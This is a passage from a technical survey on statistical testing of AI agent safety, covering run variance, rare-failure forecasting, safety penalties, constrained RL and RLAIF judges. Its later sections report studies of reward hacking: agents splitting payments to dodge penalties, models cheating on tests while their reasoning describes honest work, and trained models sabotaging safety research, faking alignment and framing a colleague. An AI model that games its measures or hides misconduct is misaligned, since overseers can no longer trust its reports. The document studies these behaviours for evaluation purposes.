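These calculations assume independent runs. Test suites often break this assumption by repeating scenarios, because writing a new one takes more work than rerunning an old one. Suppose the shop's 300 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios with 10 runs each. If the agent behaves the same way every time in a given scenario, the shop has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 1%.

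Most cases lie in between. With m runs of each scenario, n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses this quantity to measure how consistently agents behave. If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 300 runs are worth about 55, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 5.5%. The shop can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, since the results don't vary, so it has to use earlier tests or assume the worst.

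Different questions can form a cluster too. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this clustering in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same adjustment almost doubled the standard error in a test that translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. AgentDyn's 560 cases come from 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals, and a goal that defeats a defence in one task may well defeat it in others.

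One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, together with all their rewordings, from the test results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The paper cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) provides free software for clustered and paired comparisons, all based on decades-old methods.

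### Variation between runs

The largest study of how agents' results vary from run to run, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested three models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported software fault. The study ran each model with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run.

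Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one task, two runs of the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (word fragments), then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the fault. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found that the same model, starting from an identical state, scored 0.000 in one run of an office task and 0.679 in another.

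Lowering the temperature to zero did not eliminate this noise in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, partly because of rounding in the hardware. It also changed the agent's behavior, since one combination solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for a similar reason. Researchers should test an agent at the temperature at which people will use it.

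Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole suite for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to those 500 tasks. To draw conclusions about other tasks, a researcher also has to allow for the choice of tasks, and repeated runs can't reduce that uncertainty. If x is the agent's average score on a task, σ² the variance between runs of the same task, and K the number of runs per task, Miller's formula for the variance of the overall score is

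(Var(x) + mean of σ²/K) / n.

In his example, where the chance of success on a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the mean of σ² is 1/6. Running 500 tasks four times each gives twice the variance of running 2,000 different tasks once each. If the shop has a large stock of past requests, it should usually test ones it hasn't used yet before repeating any.

Repetition is instead useful for finding requests that the agent usually, but not always, handles safely. One coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. Angell and colleagues found a much larger gap for safety. They gave chat models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it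 gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

### Training seeds

A technique that works through training, such as a safety penalty, adds another source of chance. Training depends on random choices, set by a number called the seed, so two agents trained the same way can have different unsafe rates. Suppose the shop trains three agents with the same penalty and measures unsafe rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. The mean is 3%, but with only three agents the 95% interval runs from zero to about 9.6%. Testing each agent 10,000 more times would hardly narrow that interval. With ten agents and the same spread, it would be about 1.1% to 4.9%.

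Limited computing resources often prevent researchers from doing many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showing that, as reinforcement learning benchmarks came to require more computation, researchers came to rely on only a few runs per task. Small simulations make more runs practical. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used 30 seeds for its own method in a simple grid world and 10 for each rival method.

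The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. If the shop has already chosen one trained agent and will not retrain it, it only has to test that agent. If it wants to know whether the penalty works, or plans to retrain every few months, it needs to test agents trained from several seeds.

### Many comparisons at once

At a significance level of 5%, one in 20 comparisons between equally effective techniques will show a difference. If a researcher compares nine useless defences with no defence, the probability that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, assuming the comparisons are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For nine comparisons, the level becomes 0.56%, and distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 3,850 runs of each technique instead of 2,300.

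*agent-risk* (2026) applies the same idea to certifying changes to agents. Its test uses upper limits on two unknown quantities and gives each limit half of the permitted error, so that both hold together at the stated confidence.

Unreported comparisons cause the same problem. Suppose the shop tries 20 wordings of an instruction on 200 requests each, and the true unsafe rate is 5% for every wording. The best wording will typically show about 5 failures, or 2.5%, and seem to halve the rate. The shop can avoid this mistake by testing that wording again on new requests.

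### Failures too rare to observe

Even a large test may contain none of the failures that matter most. An error that costs $400,000 and happens once in a million requests adds only 40 cents to the average cost of a request. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) therefore gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. But that weighting still requires some information about what those outcomes are and how often they occur.

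*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets this information from tests in which nothing went wrong. A request that got a safe answer in a test may still have a chance of producing a harmful one. The paper uses this chance, called the request's elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by sampling many answers from the model or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

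The method then has four steps:

1. Calculate p for each of the m requests in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the point where that share is 1/n, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n future requests.

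The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of a few standard distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the shop's test requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an improper payment, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Between these two points, −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight line continues, −log p falls by another quarter each time requests become ten times rarer. For the riskiest request in a month of 100,000, it would be about 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

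Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

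The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative, but some forecasts are useless, and the shop would not know in advance which ones.

The researchers also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action under different developer instructions. The average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently as an agent with real tools.

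### Where extrapolation breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of such forecasts into parts. Some is noise from having only a few high scores. Some comes from the shape of the curve, because a straight line will be too low if the scores bend upwards beyond the range of the test. The forecast can also fail because future use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacked. If one refund request in 10,000 involves a customer who has died, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none, while a normal month will have about ten. If the agent handles these badly, a line fitted to its scores on other requests won't show it.

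They then tried the method on real user messages labeled toxic in a dataset, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated their requests automatically from fixed instructions, which may have made those requests more uniform than real messages.

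Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its rare failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic messages, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 for a small model. But they warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. A model might learn to avoid offensive words at the start of a reply and use them later.

Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, which would be doubtful for an agent facing fraudsters who change their methods. They checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test.

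### Cheaper estimates for single requests

All these forecasts depend on good estimates of each request's elicitation probability, which plain sampling is slow to produce. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers much more often, then sample from that version. To correct for the change, they count each harmful answer as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.2 in the altered model and 0.00002 in the original counts as 0.0001 of a failure. Safe answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. This method matched the results of plain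 sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

These estimates also showed that a result for one wording of a request is weak evidence about another wording. Angell and colleagues had a different model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. They then accurately forecast the risk of unseen requests from 30% of the reworded ones. But since they split the requests at random, most of the unseen ones probably had close variants in that 30%, which would have made the forecast easier.

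The shop could not use this method on a model it accesses only through another company's service, because altering the model requires its internal weights. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead, periodically shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) addresses which requests to run again when the budget is fixed.

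All of these methods are harder to apply to agents than to chat models. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies and left longer interactions to future work. In a task with many steps, the correction becomes a product of one ratio per step, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Yet *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) says the need is greatest for long tasks, since a single run that deletes a database or makes an irreversible payment can outweigh any number of successful ones.

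## Testing reward shaping and safety penalties

A tester has to judge reward shaping and penalties by the agents that training produces. Penalties are meant to change which behaviour earns the most reward, but some shaping rewards cannot change this, so the two need different tests.

### Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it. Designers therefore add small rewards for progress, but these can backfire. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every step costs 1 point and every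 step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain points forever by stepping back and forth.

The lecture is about a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

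F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and a step forward raises the potential by 3, a step back lowers it by 3. One step each way now costs 2 points, the same as with no shaping.

The same cancellation happens over a whole task. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

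Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the score of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward has this property in every environment.

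This is a limitation for safety. Suppose the shop assigns a potential of −10 to every state in which the refund agent has made an unapproved payment. With γ at 1, the agent loses 10 points when it makes the payment and gets them back when it closes the case, so if paying without approval was the best policy before shaping, it is still the best policy afterward.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A tester should therefore measure how quickly the agent learns and how much harm it does while learning. If shaping seems to make the trained agent safer, the agent has probably not reached the best policy yet, and further training could remove the difference.

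Even the gain in learning speed may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run and found only a marginal improvement. The method's advantage over ordinary shaping was that results depended less on the size of the added rewards.

### How large a penalty has to be

A large enough penalty does change the best policy. Suppose the refund agent earns 8 points for a request if it first checks the receipt with the courier, and 10 if it skips the check. Skipping the check leads to an improper payment 5% of the time. With a penalty of P points for each improper payment, skipping earns 10 − 0.05P on average, so checking is the better policy only if P is more than 40.

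If the true risk is 1%, the penalty must exceed 200. In general, it must exceed the extra reward from the shortcut divided by the probability of harm, so rarer harms need larger penalties. The shop might choose a penalty of 50 because it believes the risk is 5%. If the risk were really 1%, skipping the check would earn 9.5 points on average, and the agent would learn to skip it.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the penalty stands for. If 50 points accurately reflects the damage from an improper payment, skipping the check is the right decision at a 1% risk. If the shop wants the agent to check every receipt regardless, the penalty is too small. An evaluation that reports only total reward, including the penalty, would miss this failure.

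Very large penalties slow learning. With a risk of 1% and a penalty of 400, skipping the check earns 6 points on average, 2 less than checking, but 99 attempts out of 100 earn the full 10. The standard deviation of a single attempt is about 40 points, so the agent needs about 1,600 attempts to estimate the average to within a standard error of 1 point, and would make about 16 improper payments during those attempts.

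Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards are within a known range. It replaces the reward for an unsafe outcome with

(R_min − R_max) × D / C,

or with R_min if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a step. D is the longest time the agent can be expected to take to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a safe outcome. In the refund example, with one step and rewards between 0 and 10, C is 0.05 and the formula gives −200. A reward of −30 (10 minus the penalty of 40) would be enough here, but the formula also has to cover cases in which checking the receipt earns nothing. At a 1% risk, it gives −1,000.

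The designer rarely knows C or D, so the researchers' algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's predictions of future reward and increases it as the agent runs into unsafe states. The researchers tested penalties of different sizes in a small grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and a quarter of its moves are random. As expected, large penalties lengthened training.

### Budgets for harm

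In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on harm instead of a penalty for it. The environment outputs a cost alongside the reward, for example 1 for each improper payment. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return J among those whose expected cost J_C is at most a budget d.

The most common way to do this is to train the agent on

J − λ(J_C − d),

where λ is a multiplier that can't go below zero. The training program raises λ when the agent is over budget and lowers it when the agent is under budget. The multiplier is therefore a penalty that adjusts itself. Researchers call these methods Lagrangian, after the mathematical technique they use.

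Suppose the shop tolerates up to one improper payment per 100 requests. If skipping the check carries a 5% risk of an improper payment, the agent can skip it for 20% of requests and will earn 8.4 points on average. The multiplier settles near 40, where checking and skipping are equally good for the agent. If the risk is only 1%, the agent can always skip the check without exceeding the budget, and the multiplier falls to zero. The shop has to decide how much harm it will accept, but it doesn't need to know the risk in advance.

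A budget on average cost does not limit the cost of any single episode (one run of a task). An agent with a budget of 25 still meets it if 90 out of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other 10 cost 250 each. Meeting the budget ensures only that at most a quarter of episodes cost four times the budget or more, because a larger share would push the average over the limit.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives an example of such uneven costs. It trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to the standard training algorithm PPO. Over six training runs with 200 test episodes each, the mean cost was 36.1. The agents stayed within budget in 79.2% of episodes, but their cost was more than four times the budget in 13.2%, which is nearly two-thirds of the episodes that went over.

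The paper's own method, which adds signals from a model that interprets images, reduced that 13.2% to 12.7%. With 1,200 episodes per method, the standard error of this 0.5-point difference is about 1.4 points, even if the episodes are independent. Two of the six pairs of runs favoured the older method, and the paper concludes that there was no detectable improvement.

For payments or personal data, a tester should therefore report the share of episodes with any violation and the worst few per cent of costs, as well as the mean cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does part of this. It sets the budget to zero for all ten older methods in its comparison and reports each method's safety probability alongside its reward and cost. It does not count a method as the best on reward if its safety probability is below 50%.

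### Measuring harm during and after training

Most comparisons report three numbers: the return, the cost per episode at the end of training, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. Two methods can produce equally safe agents even though one caused ten times as much harm during training. The difference hardly matters if the refund agent trains on invented customers and money, but if it learns from live requests, every improper payment during training is a real loss.

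A filter that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions can reduce harm during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce violations without making the agent worse at its task. But an agent that has always had a filter may not learn to act safely without one.

Hamilton and colleagues tested for this by training 880 agents with different combinations of penalties and run-time checks, using ten seeds for each combination. They then ran every agent 100 times with the checks on and off. In one set-up, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two dimensions. Agents trained with checks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks on, but only 34% with them off. When the researchers also penalised an agent each time a check intervened, the figures were 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional version, agents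 trained with this penalty did about equally well either way, at 89% and 92%.

Across all the experiments, agents trained with a plain penalty and no checks were consistently among the best when tested without checks. They were free to break the rules during training, so this method suits a simulator better than a live system. Hamilton and colleagues add that whether an agent came to depend on the checks varied with the random seed.

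### Comparisons of constrained methods

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for comparing methods under identical conditions. Its 72 test suites combine simulated robots, from a simple point to a drone and a humanoid, with tasks such as reaching a goal, pushing a ball or chasing a target. The researchers compared seven safety methods with TRPO, a training algorithm that ignores cost. They built all seven on TRPO, with the same network and target cost of zero, and divided each method's return, cost and cost rate by TRPO's.

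Even with a target of zero, the Lagrangian methods and those based on constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had trouble eliminating violations. CPO limits each training update so that the predicted cost stays within budget. It kept rewards close to TRPO's but was less safe with complex robots. Lagrangian methods were the safest group overall, although they earned much less reward on the more complex robots. CPO has a theoretical bound on how far it can exceed the budget, while Lagrangian methods have no guarantee of meeting it, but this bound did not make CPO safer in these tests.

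The results are less clear for a third group of methods, which add a separate layer to correct each action. The paper reports in one passage that these methods reduced cost more than the others, but in another it ranks them last on safety in four representative suites. They seem to have worked well on simple robots and poorly on complex ones. They also had no constraint for the first third of training, which raises their cost during training regardless of how well the correction works.

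Harder tests showed the differences between the methods more clearly. When the researchers replaced fixed hazards with ones that move towards the robot, the gap in cost between two of the Lagrangian methods widened. But dividing by TRPO's cost makes it impossible to see how high the remaining cost is.

Newer comparisons mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, or benchmarks modelled on it. *CRAX* (2026) is a faster benchmark that tests each method with ten seeds and calls a method safe in an environment if its cost is below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in more environments than any other standard method and was the only one to meet every limit on the two harder levels. GUARD's finding that a learned multiplier is hard to beat on safety has therefore held up on a different benchmark. But a pass mark of 25 doesn't distinguish a cost of 24 from a cost of 1. *SGPC* (2026)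 deals with this by testing at limits of 25, 15 and 5, with five seeds each.

Results can also depend on when in training a method is tested. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in simulated rooms with a cost budget of 5, using ten seeds. One existing method looked promising halfway through training but later stopped following safe routes. With several rooms, most methods earned either a high reward at a high cost or a low reward at a low cost. Only the paper's own method combined high reward with low cost. This result needs independent confirmation because Hamilton and colleagues often found such comparisons to be unfair.

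All these agents are simulated robots or vehicles, and the simulator records their safety violations exactly. A shop can't record improper payments as exactly, because some look like proper ones. It is still unclear how well the rankings carry over to language-model agents.

### Reward hacking

Penalties and budgets both depend on measuring harm, and an agent can learn to lower the measured harm without reducing the actual harm. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture.

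Suppose the refund agent makes unapproved payments above $50 in 5% of requests. After the shop trains it with a penalty for each such payment, the rate falls to 0.2%, an apparent reduction of 96%. But the agent has learned to split large refunds into payments of $45. When staff add up the payments for each order, they find that the agent has paid out more than $50 without approval in 4% of requests, so the real reduction is only 20%.

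The shop found this out because it had kept a better measure out of training. Such a measure must not be used to train the agent, and is usually too slow or expensive for that anyway, but staff can apply it to a few hundred requests at several points during training. If both measures improve at first and then only the training measure keeps improving, the agent has probably started to exploit it. The same thing can happen when a learned model supplies the reward and the agent is trained heavily against it.

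Researchers can measure cheating by coding agents exactly, without a judge. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) uses 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, so any program that passes must have cheated, for instance by ending the test run before it checks anything. This method does not show how often the agent would cheat on problems it could solve honestly.

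Reading the agent's written reasoning is a less reliable method. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks where the models could cheat. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, but they never saw Kimi K2.5 do so. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found a worse problem. When they penalised a model for drifting too far from its original version, a common practice in training, its reasoning more often described an honest attempt even though the submitted program cheated. They saw this in only a few runs and do not claim that the penalty caused it.

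Designers can't assume that they have closed every loophole either. Yudelson and Ivanov varied their tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did.

### From cheating in training to other misconduct

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking can lead to misconduct beyond the tasks where the agent learned it. According to later papers that describe the experiment, researchers at Anthropic told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through invented documents in its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, they tested it in unrelated situations, and it sabotaged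 safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

Yudelson and Ivanov report that three mitigations worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model safety training on a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. A model trained this way still cheats, but it does not learn to associate cheating with being a bad model. Jose and Stastny report that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the mitigations that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested.

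Outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks, so three groups tried to reproduce the result with open models and tasks. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The table shows the runs in which the models had learned the tricks from documents. In the test in the last column, a model working for a trading firm can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

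| Model and seed | Average misconduct | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% |

The framing test accounts for most of the average, and the two seeds of the smaller model differ by 26 points on it. The researchers dropped two of the original six tests as unsuitable for open models and reported rates for the other four, but the published averages equal the sum of those four rates divided by six. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 12.8% to 19.3%.

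As a control, Golechha and colleagues also trained the same models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model was clearly worse after learning to cheat than after this honest training. The difference was less certain for the smaller model because honest training had also made it slightly worse. If they had compared the cheating models only with the untrained ones, they would have attributed all of the change to cheating.

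Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking led to almost no broader misalignment. Their two models cheated often, including on new kinds of coding tasks, but their misalignment scores were about zero on the six tests from the original experiment. The only exception was that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one test, as it had before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code. Reward hacking may not have had this effect because the models discovered the tricks themselves, without documents that presented reward hacking as a single trait. Another possible explanation is that they learned the many different tricks as a collection of techniques instead of a general attitude. The researchers also concede that their training may have been too weak.

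Jose and Stastny did reproduce the spread, using Llama 3.3 70B and scoring each trained model on ten measures of misconduct. They also have the clearest comparison of mitigations, with five training runs per condition. Models that had learned to cheat without any mitigation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, models cheated just as much but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes also kept misconduct low.

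The researchers then tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model accepted this view when questioned and defended it in debate, so asking for its opinions alone would have suggested that the mitigation worked. But after the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, all higher than in the five runs with no mitigation. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four separates the scores this completely, which gives a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. The result held when the researchers left out one test on which the documents alone had raised misconduct.

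The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. In tests by Golechha and colleagues, misconduct on two measures was highest with prompts that permitted cheating. But they trained only one model for each of six wordings, and most of the rates were low. In a later discussion, they agreed that the experiment is weak evidence either way. Jose and Stastny's experiment is stronger evidence because it used five runs per condition, though it covered one model and one set of tasks.

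Inoculation prompting also does not stop the cheating itself. A refund agent trained this way might never frame a colleague but still split every large refund into payments of $45. The shop would need to measure both kinds of misconduct, and it should close any loophole it knows of before training.

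## Testing reinforcement learning from AI feedback

An agent trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can learn to exploit the mistakes of the model that judges it, just as it can exploit a badly chosen penalty. Researchers therefore have to test the judge as well as the agent.

### The steps of the method

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used RLAIF to train a chat assistant without any human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The training had five steps:

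1. The researchers wrote 16 principles. One asked which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
2. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model gave two answers to each prompt. A judge model read both answers and one principle, and gave the probability that each answer was the better one.
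4. A reward model learned from these judgments to give any single answer a score. It also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to give answers with higher scores.

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) also replaced human raters with a model. Some versions of the method have no separate reward model and instead use the AI rater's grade as the reward or train the agent directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

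Each part can fail in its own way, as the refund agent shows.

| Part | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | They don't mention splitting a refund into small payments | Staff apply them to past requests and note where they give no clear answer |
| Judge | It prefers long, polite answers to correct ones | Compare its choices with those of staff for each type of request |
| Reward model | It gives high scores to unfamiliar kinds of answer | Check its scores on answers from the trained agent |
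| Trained agent | It behaves well only on requests like those in training | Measure its unsafe rate and utility on new kinds of request |

The judge's written reasoning can't replace these tests. Bai and colleagues found that the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores.

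### Agreement between the judge and people

Bai and colleagues tested models as possible judges on 438 pairs of answers, having already decided which answer in each pair was better. Models chose correctly well over 90% of the time on the 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. In some of these, both answers were harmless, but one was evasive and the other useful. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned in writing before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgments.

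Raw agreement can be misleading if most cases have the same correct answer. If staff consider 95% of proposed refunds proper, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge that approves everything has a kappa of zero, meaning that it agrees with human raters no more often than chance would predict. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.478 between human raters and the model that scores safety in the ToolEmu benchmark, which is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

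Even a corrected average doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each agree with the shop's staff on 90% of comparisons. One makes random mistakes across all types of request. The right action still wins nine out of ten comparisons in the reward model's training data, so the agent learns the right action. The other judge is always wrong when the customer sends a photograph, which happens in 10% of requests, and always right otherwise. The agent learns the wrong action for all 10,000 requests a month that include a photograph.

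A tester can find such patterns by measuring agreement separately for each type of request, but this takes more data. If the shop spread 438 comparisons evenly over 16 types of request, each type would have about 27. At 90% agreement, the standard error for one type would be almost 6 percentage points.

Human checks may also miss the same mistakes as the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research. It predicts that optimisation will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and that models with shared weights and training data will make more closely correlated mistakes than people do. A second judge built from the same model would therefore be a weak check on the first.

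### How training magnifies a bias

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A wins a share q of comparisons with answer B, the difference between their scores is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

Reinforcement learning then looks for high scores but charges the agent for moving away from its original behaviour. A number β sets the size of the charge. In the best policy under this objective, the probability of an answer is proportional to

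its original probability × e^(r/β).

Combining the two formulas shows that training multiplies the odds of A over B by (q / (1 − q)) raised to the power 1/β. Suppose that before training, the refund agent is equally likely to split a payment or ask staff for approval, and the judge prefers splitting 60% of the time because the customer gets the money sooner. With a β of 1, the trained agent splits 60% of payments. With a β of 0.1, the odds of splitting become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it splits about 98%. Real training often stops before it reaches this optimum, but it can still make the agent strongly favor an action that the judge only slightly prefers.

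Overconfident judges make the problem worse. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities were fairly accurate when it answered immediately. When it reasoned in writing first, it usually settled on one answer and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the trained model's answers less extreme. Lowering a label from 99% to 60% reduces the implied score difference from 4.6 to 0.4. Under this limit, however, a flagrant violation counts no more than a slightly worse answer.

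Training can also lead the agent to give kinds of answers that nobody has tested the judge on. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the answer pairs and to start reinforcement learning, so the reward model at first scored answers like those it was trained on, but the answers change as training continues. With too much training, their assistant became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The shop should therefore have staff check the judge again on answers from the trained agent.

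### The trained model

Bai and colleagues evaluated the finished assistant by having crowdworkers talk to pairs of models and choose the better answer at each turn. From about 18,400 choices, they concluded that models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback. The models trained on AI feedback were also almost never evasive.

This comparison partly favoured AI feedback. The human feedback came from an earlier period, when crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. In the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections over equally harmless evasive ones. The models trained on the earlier feedback therefore lost points for the evasiveness it had encouraged. A fairer comparison would have collected new human feedback under the new instructions.

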